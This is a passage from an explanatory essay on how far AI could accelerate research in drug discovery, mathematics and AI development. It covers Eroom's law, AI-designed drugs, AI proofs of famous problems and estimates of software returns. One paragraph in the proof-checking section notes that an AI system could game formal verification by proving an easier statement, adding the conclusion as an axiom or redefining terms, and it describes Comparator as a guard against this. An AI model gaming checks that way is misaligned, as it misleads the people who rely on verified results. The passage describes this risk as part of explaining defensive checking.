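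### What biologists did with the predictions

Hill and Stein found no decline in crystallographers' work after AlphaFold, which suggests that it didn't simply replace experiments. Up to early 2024, experimenters deposited new structures at the same rate as before or slightly faster, and they kept publishing them in leading journals. But many now used AlphaFold's predictions as the first guess in molecular replacement. For proteins unlike any that experimenters had already solved, the share of X-ray structures that relied on molecular replacement rose from just under 50% to about 70%.

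Hill and Stein also looked at the rest of protein research, using a sample of about 547,000 proteins. They compared proteins whose shape AlphaFold had revealed for the first time with those that already had an experimental structure. After 2021, papers about the first group increased by 16 to 25% relative to papers about the second, and by 2024 the gap had reached 35 to 40%. Part of this may be biologists switching from one protein to another, and the comparison doesn't measure whether they made more discoveries in total.

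One team had been trying to learn how sperm and egg cells recognise each other in zebrafish. AlphaFold predicted that Tmem81, a protein nobody had connected with reproduction, was part of the mechanism, and the team then confirmed this in the laboratory.

Early drug research, by contrast, showed no clear shift towards proteins with newly revealed structures by 2024. Hill and Stein measured this by counting published tests of whether particular compounds attach to particular proteins. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of their tests secret. Still, the likely explanation is that a protein's shape does not show whether blocking it would help a patient. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, but approved drugs act on only about 15% of them.

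The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which studies innovation policy, reached more enthusiastic conclusions after analysing 5 million papers, patents and structures. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the analysis suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures, and that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite work linked to AlphaFold2 as typical work in structural biology. The Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges that DeepMind commissioned the study. A more serious problem is that, according to other research that Hill and Stein cite, the most productive structural biologists were also the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, so they would probably have submitted some of the extra structures without it.

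### From a target to an approved drug

The HIV drug saquinavir shows how a protein structure can lead to a medicine. Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers showed that the virus could not infect new cells without one of its proteins, a protease. This made the protease a *target*, a protein that a drug might block. Crystallographers solved its structure in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to fit snugly into it. After tests in animals and then in people, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved saquinavir in 1995. Six years from structure to approval was exceptionally quick, because regulators were hurrying to deal with the epidemic.

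In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues, most of them at the drug company Eli Lilly, published typical figures for each stage in *How to Improve R&D Productivity*. The costs include the projects that fail along the way:

| Stage | Time | Share that pass | Projects per approved drug | Spending per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a compound | 4.5 years | 51% | 24.3 | $219 million |
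| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | 12.4 | $62 million |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | 1.5 years | 54% | 8.6 | $128 million |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | 2.5 years | 34% | 4.6 | $185 million |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 2.5 years | 70% | 1.6 | $235 million |
| Review by the regulator | 1.5 years | 91% | 1.1 | $44 million |

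This adds up to 13.5 years and $873 million, or nearly $1.8 billion if we count the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. The table leaves out the earlier biological research that links a target to a disease.

Other estimates of the cost differ widely. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a median of $985 million, based on public data about mostly small and mid-sized companies, and a mean of $2.8 billion, based on confidential data from ten large ones. The failure rates are also uncertain. In the table, about 12% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market, the same as the industry figure for 2026 in KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. But according to the FDA's guide, as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, only 25 to 30% of drugs pass Phase 3, which would imply an overall rate of about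 6%.

### Eroom's law

Drug research had already been through one period in which individual steps became much faster or cheaper. *Managing risks in drug discovery* notes that sequencing the first human genome took more than ten years and $3 billion, and that the same job later took a few days and $1,000. Chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many compounds per year, and the labour needed to calculate a protein structure from X-ray data fell at least a thousandfold, long before AlphaFold.

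Over the same decades, new drugs became much more expensive to develop. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three co-authors called this Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the total fall at about 80-fold. Research productivity for chips fell almost as fast, but chips improved exponentially, while the number of new drugs per year stayed roughly flat.

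Scannell and his co-authors proposed four main causes. First, a new drug must improve on the good drugs doctors already have, many of which are now cheap. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because few people would write new pop songs if the Beatles' records were free and nobody tired of them. Second, regulators demand more evidence after each disaster and seldom relax the rules. Third, companies got into the habit of adding staff and money to projects. Fourth, companies moved from testing a few compounds in animals to screening enormous numbers against a single protein, and may have overestimated how well this predicts what happens in patients.

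*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) criticizes the usual explanation for diminishing returns, that researchers found the easy drugs first. It argues that people who use this explanation rarely say what made the early drugs easy to find, and that they underestimate how hard those discoveries were at the time. The explanation can also be circular, if the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that finding them costs more. Competition from older drugs, known as the Beatles problem, makes a new drug less valuable but no harder to discover.

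Scannell and Bosley suggest that the drug industry ran out of good tests. When a test on animals or cells accurately predicts a drug's effect in people, companies soon use it to find effective drugs and then have little reason to keep using it. The diseases that still lack effective drugs are the ones with misleading tests. Antibiotics that kill bacteria in a dish usually kill them in a patient too, but many compounds have helped mice with a version of Alzheimer's disease and then failed in people.

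They calculate that a small improvement in a test can be worth more than a tenfold increase in the number of compounds tested. As a simplified example, suppose that test scores and real benefits both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. The best-scoring compound out of 10,000 will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average in patients. With a correlation of 0.5, the best-scoring compound out of only 1,000 will be about 1.6 standard deviations better. This is encouraging if superintelligence can improve the tests, but much less so if it mainly supplies more compounds.

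The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. The FDA approved 21 new drugs that year and 50 in 2024. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that approvals per billion dollars had begun to rise. They credited better genetic evidence about targets, earlier decisions to abandon weak drugs, and a shift towards rare diseases, where regulators often accept smaller trials. Choosing diseases with easier trials doesn't improve the research itself, so the recovery may overstate the progress. The average research cost of a new drug also rose by 43% between 2009 and 2018, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*.

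### AI-designed drugs by late 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Japan's Takeda, which expects a decision in early 2027. In its final trials, which included nearly 3,000 patients, about 70% of those who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. But zasocitinib is a doubtful example of AI discovery. Nimbus Therapeutics found the compound in 2020 by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and Nimbus's head of research declines to call it an AI drug. AIAIAI.FYI also lists two drugs in Phase 3 trials: GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines improved with AI, and rentosertib, for lung scarring.

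Most of the others are at earlier stages. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a count of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. In 2023, 67 of them were still in trials, mostly in Phases 1 and 2. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 24 had completed Phase 1 by the end of that year and 21 of those (88%) had succeeded, compared with a historical range of 40 to 65%. In Phase 2, only about 40% succeeded, which is close to normal.

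If AI raised the Phase 1 pass rate in the table to 88% and changed nothing else, the share of drugs that get from Phase 1 to the market would rise from 12% to 19%. The evidence on AI-discovered drugs is thin, though. The Phase 2 figure comes from only ten drugs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 74%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results come from the companies themselves, which use the label "AI-discovered" loosely. Many of the drugs also act on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

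The difference between the phases makes sense, however. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it, and chemists have a lot of data on such properties to train AI on. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that nobody understands well. Several prominent AI drugs have failed to show enough benefit, including REC-994 from Recursion Pharmaceuticals. A drug from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

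Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test so far of what AI can do in drug discovery from beginning to end. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The disease gradually scars the lungs, and patients typically live for two to four years after diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the work took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate. Insilico Medicine (2026) says this normally takes two and a half to four years.

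After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, researchers gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The main aim was to check safety, and side effects were about equally common in every group. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo.

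The result is promising but far from conclusive, because each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC gives 95% confidence intervals of 11 to 186 ml for the highest dose and −116 to 76 ml for placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of 119 ml between the groups, give or take about 130 ml, so chance could still explain it. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

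The Phase 3 trial should settle the question. It began treating patients in September 2026 and will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 people over 52 weeks. Insilico's researchers expect the main results in October 2029.

### If discovery took no time

If a superintelligence could produce a drug candidate, already tested in cells and animals, on the day someone asked for it, this would remove 5.5 of the 13.5 years in the table above. A new drug would still take eight years, so the whole path would be only about 1.7 times faster. Spending per approved drug would fall only from $873 million to $592 million, because roughly two-thirds of the money goes to trials and review.

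More candidates could still lead to more drugs, since companies can run trials at the same time. But KSL reports that the industry already spends about $140 billion a year on human trials. Testing a hundred times as many candidates in the same way would cost $14 trillion a year, nearly half the output of the United States, and there might not be enough patients for the trials.

Knowing in advance which drugs will fail would be more useful. If the pass rate in Phase 2 doubled from 34% to 68%, companies would need half as many projects at every stage through Phase 2, and spending per approved drug would fall to about $576 million. That would save slightly more than making all discovery and animal work free. If every project succeeded, a new drug would cost about $264 million, less than a third of the original figure.

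Better prediction could save patients a lot of time, even though it would not shorten the eight years for any one drug. When a failed trial discredits one theory of a disease, researchers may need years to develop and test the next. If they could correctly predict the failure, they could start on the next theory immediately.

### Predicting which drugs will fail

Some companies already claim to do this. In July 2026 the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials before the results were known, and by October five of six had turned out right. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence. The company was wrong about pelacarsen, a heart drug it had expected to work.

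Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* describes a larger project at Stanford, in which AI agents catalogued about 50,000 past trials in less than a week. The agents found that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if they acted on genes that are active mainly in one cell type and work more like an on-off switch than a dimmer. If this held for future drugs, it would raise a 12% chance of approval to about 18%. But the agents found the pattern by searching old results, so it could be weaker for new drugs.

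Genetics may offer a better route, because some mutations already show what happens when a protein is blocked in people. Some people are born with a mutation that disables a protein called PCSK9, and they have very low cholesterol and little heart disease. That gave companies good reason to expect that a drug against PCSK9 would be safe and useful, and it was. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drugs with genetic evidence behind their target were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as drugs without it. A superintelligence could probably learn much more from the genetic and medical records of millions of people, but those records would not show the effects of a molecule unlike anything people have taken.

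### How long a trial has to last

Much of the eight years goes on recruiting patients, raising money, analysing results and getting permission for the next trial, rather than waiting for the body to respond. Rentosertib's first full safety trial began in early 2022, and the Phase 3 results are due nearly eight years later. A typical Phase 2 patient took the drug for 12 weeks and a Phase 3 patient will take it for 52, which adds up to about 15 months. The 12-week trial alone took 16 months from the first patient to the last check-up.

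Covid-19 vaccines showed how far these delays can shrink. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Governments paid in advance, companies overlapped the stages of development, and about 30,000 people joined the final trial. But the virus was spreading so fast that enough participants caught it within a few months to show that the vaccine worked.

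Trials take longer to show whether a drug works when the disease progresses slowly. In the trials of nintedanib, an existing drug for pulmonary fibrosis, patients on placebo lost 200 to 240 ml of lung capacity in a year, and treated patients lost about 115 ml. After 12 weeks, the difference would be about 25 ml, which is small compared with the variation between patients. Detecting it that early would take well over a thousand people, whereas a few hundred are enough after a year. A more effective drug would need fewer patients, because detecting a benefit four times as large takes only about a sixteenth as many. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, bases his forecast for biology partly on this argument.

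Trials of heart drugs often have to wait until enough patients have had heart attacks. Novartis began its main trial of pelacarsen in late 2019 with more than 8,000 patients, and reported only in September 2026 that the drug had not reduced heart attacks and strokes. With ten times as many patients, the trial would have recorded the same number of heart attacks in a tenth of the time. But if a drug takes two years to improve the arteries, a short trial won't show the benefit, however many patients it has.

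Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign of the outcome instead. Doctors could tell that HIV drugs were working from the amount of virus in the blood, long before they could count the deaths avoided. A superintelligence might discover many more such signs, but someone would have to check each against what eventually happens to patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent sudden deaths. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

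Side effects can take even longer to appear. From the 1940s doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers in Boston linked it to a rare cancer that had appeared in some of the women's daughters, mostly in their teens. Experiments in the 1930s had connected similar hormones with cancer in animals, so a superintelligence that knew of them might well have advised against the drug. But it could not have confirmed from human evidence that such a drug was safe until the children had grown up.

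## Mathematics

Mathematicians need time to think, other people's work to read and sometimes a computer, but not particle accelerators, telescopes or patients. If research slowed down only for lack of equipment, mathematics would have no diminishing returns. If mathematics also gets harder over time, the cause must be either the problems themselves or the limits of human minds, and a superintelligence would help much more if it is the latter.

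### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the research equation) attributes diminishing returns to the limits of human minds. He argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise, which leaves each of them less able to solve a problem alone. He predicts that researchers will spend longer in education, specialise more narrowly and rely more on teams, and that economic growth will suffer.

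Shorter careers alone can explain little of the fall in research productivity. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of their career, whereas research productivity in the US economy fell by a factor of 41. Most of the burden's effect would have to come from specialisation, or from losing unusually creative years.

Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, looked for the effect among 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. The average age at which researchers first published in one of these journals rose significantly. That fits the theory, but it would also happen if more mathematicians were competing for limited space in the journals.

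Teams have grown as well. According to counts by the mathematician Jerrold Grossman, about nine in ten mathematics papers had a single author in the 1940s, and little more than half did in the 1990s. Email and cheap flights could explain part of that change. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* addresses this problem by studying the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to a large body of hidden research. After 1990, teams grew more in the parts of theoretical mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong than where they had been weak, although email reached both. Soviet emigrants may have contributed by adding potential co-authors in the strong subfields. But researchers there also specialised more and cited more of the older Soviet work, as we would expect if they had more to learn.

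The amount mathematicians must learn doesn't have to grow as fast as the literature, because new theories often replace older, messier ones. Students now learn calculus in a year or so without reading Newton.

### The test of Rescher's law

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested Rescher's logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of people in each field with the number of first-rate contributors.

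The results mostly supported Rescher's logarithmic law, although the relationship fluctuated a lot and a square-root law fitted the early phase of each field better. If a field grows from 100 researchers to 10,000, the number of first-rate contributors rises tenfold under a square-root law but only doubles under a logarithmic one. Mathematics followed the same pattern as physics, which suggests that expensive equipment isn't the only cause of diminishing returns. This comparison is little help in judging the effect of accelerators, though, because most nineteenth-century physicists still worked at a bench.

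But when Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of outstanding people, the returns were constant or increasing. In the research equation, if A is the total number of theorems and λ is 1, constant returns correspond to a β of 1 and increasing returns to a β below 1. So more mathematicians produced at least proportionally more mathematics, but not proportionally more work that historians considered first-rate. Part of the difference may be because historians can remember only a limited number of names.

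The choice of measure therefore matters for AI. A system that produces thousands of theorems could greatly increase the total while adding much less to the part that mathematicians value most.

### How AI could lift the burden

Every new mathematician has to start from arithmetic, whereas a company can train an AI system once and then run thousands of copies, each of which has read far more than any person could. If the burden of knowledge causes much of the rise in difficulty, this part of β could shrink sharply once AI systems do the research.

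Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* makes this argument for science in general. A reader of the piece who had studied number theory added the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles did most of the work of proving it, but he depended on Gerhard Frey's observation that a counterexample would produce a very strange curve in another area of mathematics. Specialists rarely notice such connections because they know little about neighbouring subfields.

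AI systems can also try problems that people neglect. The mathematician Terence Tao describes applying 20 known techniques to 1,000 problems to see which ones they solve. This should produce a burst of results followed by a slowdown, since it mainly solves easy problems that nobody had got round to.

### Results in 2026

AI systems improved quickly on difficult problems with known answers. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, the best system solved about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected edition. Checking had been a problem even for problems with known answers, as Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

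Open problems are a better test of research. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a set of 68 problems that the prolific twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 on the site that were still open in August 2026. He included only problems whose solution, if found by a human, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Earlier AI systems had solved many obscure Erdős problems with small changes to known techniques, but Bloom estimated that only three to five of the solved problems met this standard.

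Each of five AI models got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. Astra solved two problems, and the others solved none. Astra later solved three more, for a total of five, in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings.

Erdős posed one of the five problems in 1931. It concerns lists of *n* positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a list, and the largest of the first *n* is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such list must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be smaller than any chosen fraction of 2ⁿ if the list is long enough.

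Another result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented it in July 2026 and said he had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. According to the conjecture, if a formula that moves points in space using only addition and multiplication passes a certain calculus test everywhere, another formula of the same kind can undo it. Such a counterexample is unusually easy to check, because a computer can confirm that the formula passes the test and sends two different points to the same place. Adamczewski and Bloom include the result among recent cases of AI solving open problems.

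The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts under the heading *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They covered 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the groups and special cases for another 27%. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable but warned that some might contain serious mistakes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

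AI systems also produced claims about several of mathematics' most famous problems that autumn, and outsiders had checked some of them by early December:

| Problem | What it is about | Claim | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | whether the equations of fluid motion can break down | OpenAI, September | the computer-checked proof is probably sound but doesn't match the written paper |
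| Hodge conjecture, special case | which geometric shapes come from polynomial equations | OpenAI, October | still incomplete in late November |
| Yang–Mills, existence only | whether a standard theory of particle forces is mathematically sound | OpenAI, October | five physicists accepted the computer-checked proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | how the prime numbers are distributed | Alpöge with Claude, November | two organisations certified the computer-checked proof within a day |

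### The cost of each solution

Epoch's spending shows how steeply the cost per solution can rise for one AI system. The fixed-budget run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 each. All attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost nearly $70,000 each. Astra's 14 successful attempts, including repeats, cost less than $5,000 in total, so nearly all the money went on failures, among them 172 attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved.

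These are clearly diminishing returns, but a better model soon changed the prices. By 29 October, Epoch AI's web page tracking the set, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI says the average result in that release took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to $100 to $1,000 per result.

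That estimate leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI's model attempted about 11 problems for each group of results it published, so if every attempt cost the same, each published group cost between $1,100 and $11,000. The comparison with Epoch's run is loose because OpenAI also used other problems, counted partial solutions and did not require a computer-checked proof for each solution. Sutherland also advises treating claims that a single AI agent solved these problems from a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

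Still, some of Epoch's remaining problems probably became much cheaper to solve within two months, even though Astra had already solved the easiest. AI improved faster than the problems got harder, but it's unclear how long that can continue. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That is at least a thousand times the estimated cost of an average October result.

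Some of the difficulty is also inherent in mathematics. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. It follows that no program can calculate a limit on the length of the shortest proof for every provable statement, because another program could then check for a proof by trying all those up to that limit. Some short statements must therefore have shortest proofs so long that even a superintelligence would need a lot of time to write them down. Nobody knows how many of the questions that mathematicians care about require such long proofs.

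### Checking proofs by computer

Checking a proof by hand takes a lot of expert time. In a recent round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. If two referees spent a week on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, the reviews would take nearly 28 years of work in total, which mathematicians could manage once but not every month.

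Lean, a programming language for proofs, can do much of this work. The author states the theorem in code and breaks the argument into tiny steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones or from the basic axioms. Mathlib, a shared library, supplies definitions and theorems that others have already proved. Nobody has to trust the author, which matters a great deal when the author is an AI system that makes confident-sounding mistakes.

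People still have to check that the code states the right problem. An AI system could prove a similar but easier theorem, add the conclusion as an axiom, or redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial. For the Erdős problems, Epoch therefore used a program called Comparator, which accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement Epoch wrote, with the same definitions and no extra axioms. A human reviewer then needs to read only the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

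Until recently the main obstacle was translating proofs into Lean. Volunteers took nine years to write Mathlib's 2.3 million lines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof about distances between points that took 1.2 million lines to formalise. Most of those lines prove a deep theorem that the written version could cite. An AI system wrote the formalisation in about three weeks.

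Formalisation became much faster during the autumn. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof eventually ran to more than 500 pages and was not formally checked until November 2026.

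The Riemann hypothesis was an even larger test. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November, without a readable proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation behind Lean certified the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. Checking the proof by hand would have taken years, if anyone had managed it at all.

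For results that AI systems can formalise, correctness no longer looks like a serious bottleneck. In October, though, fewer than half of OpenAI's main results had Lean proofs, and a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes how a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem contained a different argument from the written one. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why will be reading an argument that nobody has verified.

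### Proofs that nobody understands

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The physicists who accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof said the same about its 1,147-page written version. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

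Mathematicians can use a result without understanding its proof. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's result on the Hodge conjecture had removed several technical difficulties from his work, although he wasn't sure that anyone understood the argument. But mathematicians can't easily reuse a technique they don't understand, and techniques are often more valuable than the theorems they were first used to prove.

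Human understanding would therefore limit the pace of mathematics only if people remained necessary for the next step. AI systems could build on a library of checked proofs without waiting for anyone to read them. People would fall behind, as Good expected, and would have to decide how much that mattered to them. AI could also help people understand its proofs by rewriting them. Bloom found a more natural way to see the solution to Erdős's 1931 problem while trying to follow it, and there is no obvious reason a later AI system couldn't do the same.

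### Posing questions and building theories

All these results answer questions that people had already asked, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that working out which intermediate results to aim for is often much harder than proving them. If good questions are scarce, a superintelligence that only answered questions would eventually run short of good ones.

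The biggest successes also relied on human theories. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. One of Stepanov's steps doesn't work for whole numbers, but Alpöge says he found a substitute and that Claude then worked out the crucial details. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the result largely a victory for human mathematics, because it depended on structures people had built.

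OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of labour held up the proof, and AI can supply labour in almost any quantity. The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, has no comparable programme to build on, and Witten guesses that a solution is a long way off. Solving the mass gap would be a much better test of whether AI can create a theory as well as complete one.

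AI may already be better at asking questions than the published results show. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in OpenAI's October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model had probably come up with them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked about this.

Good theories are also harder to test for than correct proofs, because a theory's value depends on what others later do with it. Évariste Galois founded much of modern algebra before he died in 1832, but Joseph Liouville didn't publish Galois's main papers until 1846, and the theory in them became widely known after Camille Jordan's textbook of 1870. AI mathematicians could probably try out a new theory much faster, since for much of that period hardly anyone had read Galois's work.

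## Research on AI itself

AI research differs from the other sciences because its product can help do the research. A better AI system can write code, run experiments and suggest improvements to its successor. Better chips also help engineers design the next chips, but a new chip has to be made in a factory, whereas a company can install better software on its existing computers almost immediately.

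Most studies therefore consider a narrow case, in which AI systems take over AI research while the stock of computers stays fixed. "Software" means everything except the hardware, including a model's design, training method and training data. Software has doubled when the same computers can do twice as much useful AI work. The most important quantity is *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

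The new workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about ten trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

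That estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought point out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until they became cheaper to run.

### Estimating *r* from one company's growth

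Nobody can yet observe an AI company without human researchers, so estimates of *r* come from a period when people did nearly all the work. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so *r* is the number of times software doubles in a year divided by the number of times research effort does.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives figures for OpenAI in the years after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Each year, developers needed about a third as much computing power as the year before to train a language model to the same standard, so software efficiency doubled about 1.59 times a year. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, or 1.23 doublings. Dividing 1.59 by 1.23 gives an *r* of about 1.3, which is enough for progress to accelerate.

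But the researchers also had more computers to experiment with. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, or 1.88 doublings. To combine the two inputs, Ho and Whitfill looked at OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. After some adjustments, they gave computing a weight of two-thirds and staff one-third. This assumes that companies divide their money so that an extra dollar helps research equally whether they spend it on computing or staff. With these weights, research effort doubled 1.66 times a year, which lowers *r* to 0.96.

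So the same company's data can put *r* on either side of the threshold, depending on whether computers count as research effort.

### Estimates for other kinds of software

Epoch AI, which published Ho and Whitfill's work, had earlier estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Forethought collected those estimates in March 2025. Ho and Whitfill made new ones that November, using the number of published papers in each subfield to represent the number of researchers:

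| Kind of software | Earlier estimate of *r* | Estimate from paper counts (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming, used for planning and scheduling | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 | between 1.2 and 1.9 (0.38–2.71) |
| Language models | – | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |

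Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models excludes a slowdown. Of the earlier estimates, Forethought relies mainly on the one for image recognition, because chess programs and logic solvers have less in common with the most advanced AI.

It then adjusts the figure for factors missing from the data. Improvements made after training, such as new ways of prompting a model or letting it use tools, multiply the gains from better training methods, and this might double *r*. New abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. Forethought's best guess is therefore 1 to 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of computers. At 0.5, each doubling of software would take twice as long as the last, and at 2 it would take about 30% less time. The final range therefore includes both a quick slowdown and a rapid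 acceleration, and the adjustments behind it rest on judgement rather than measurement.

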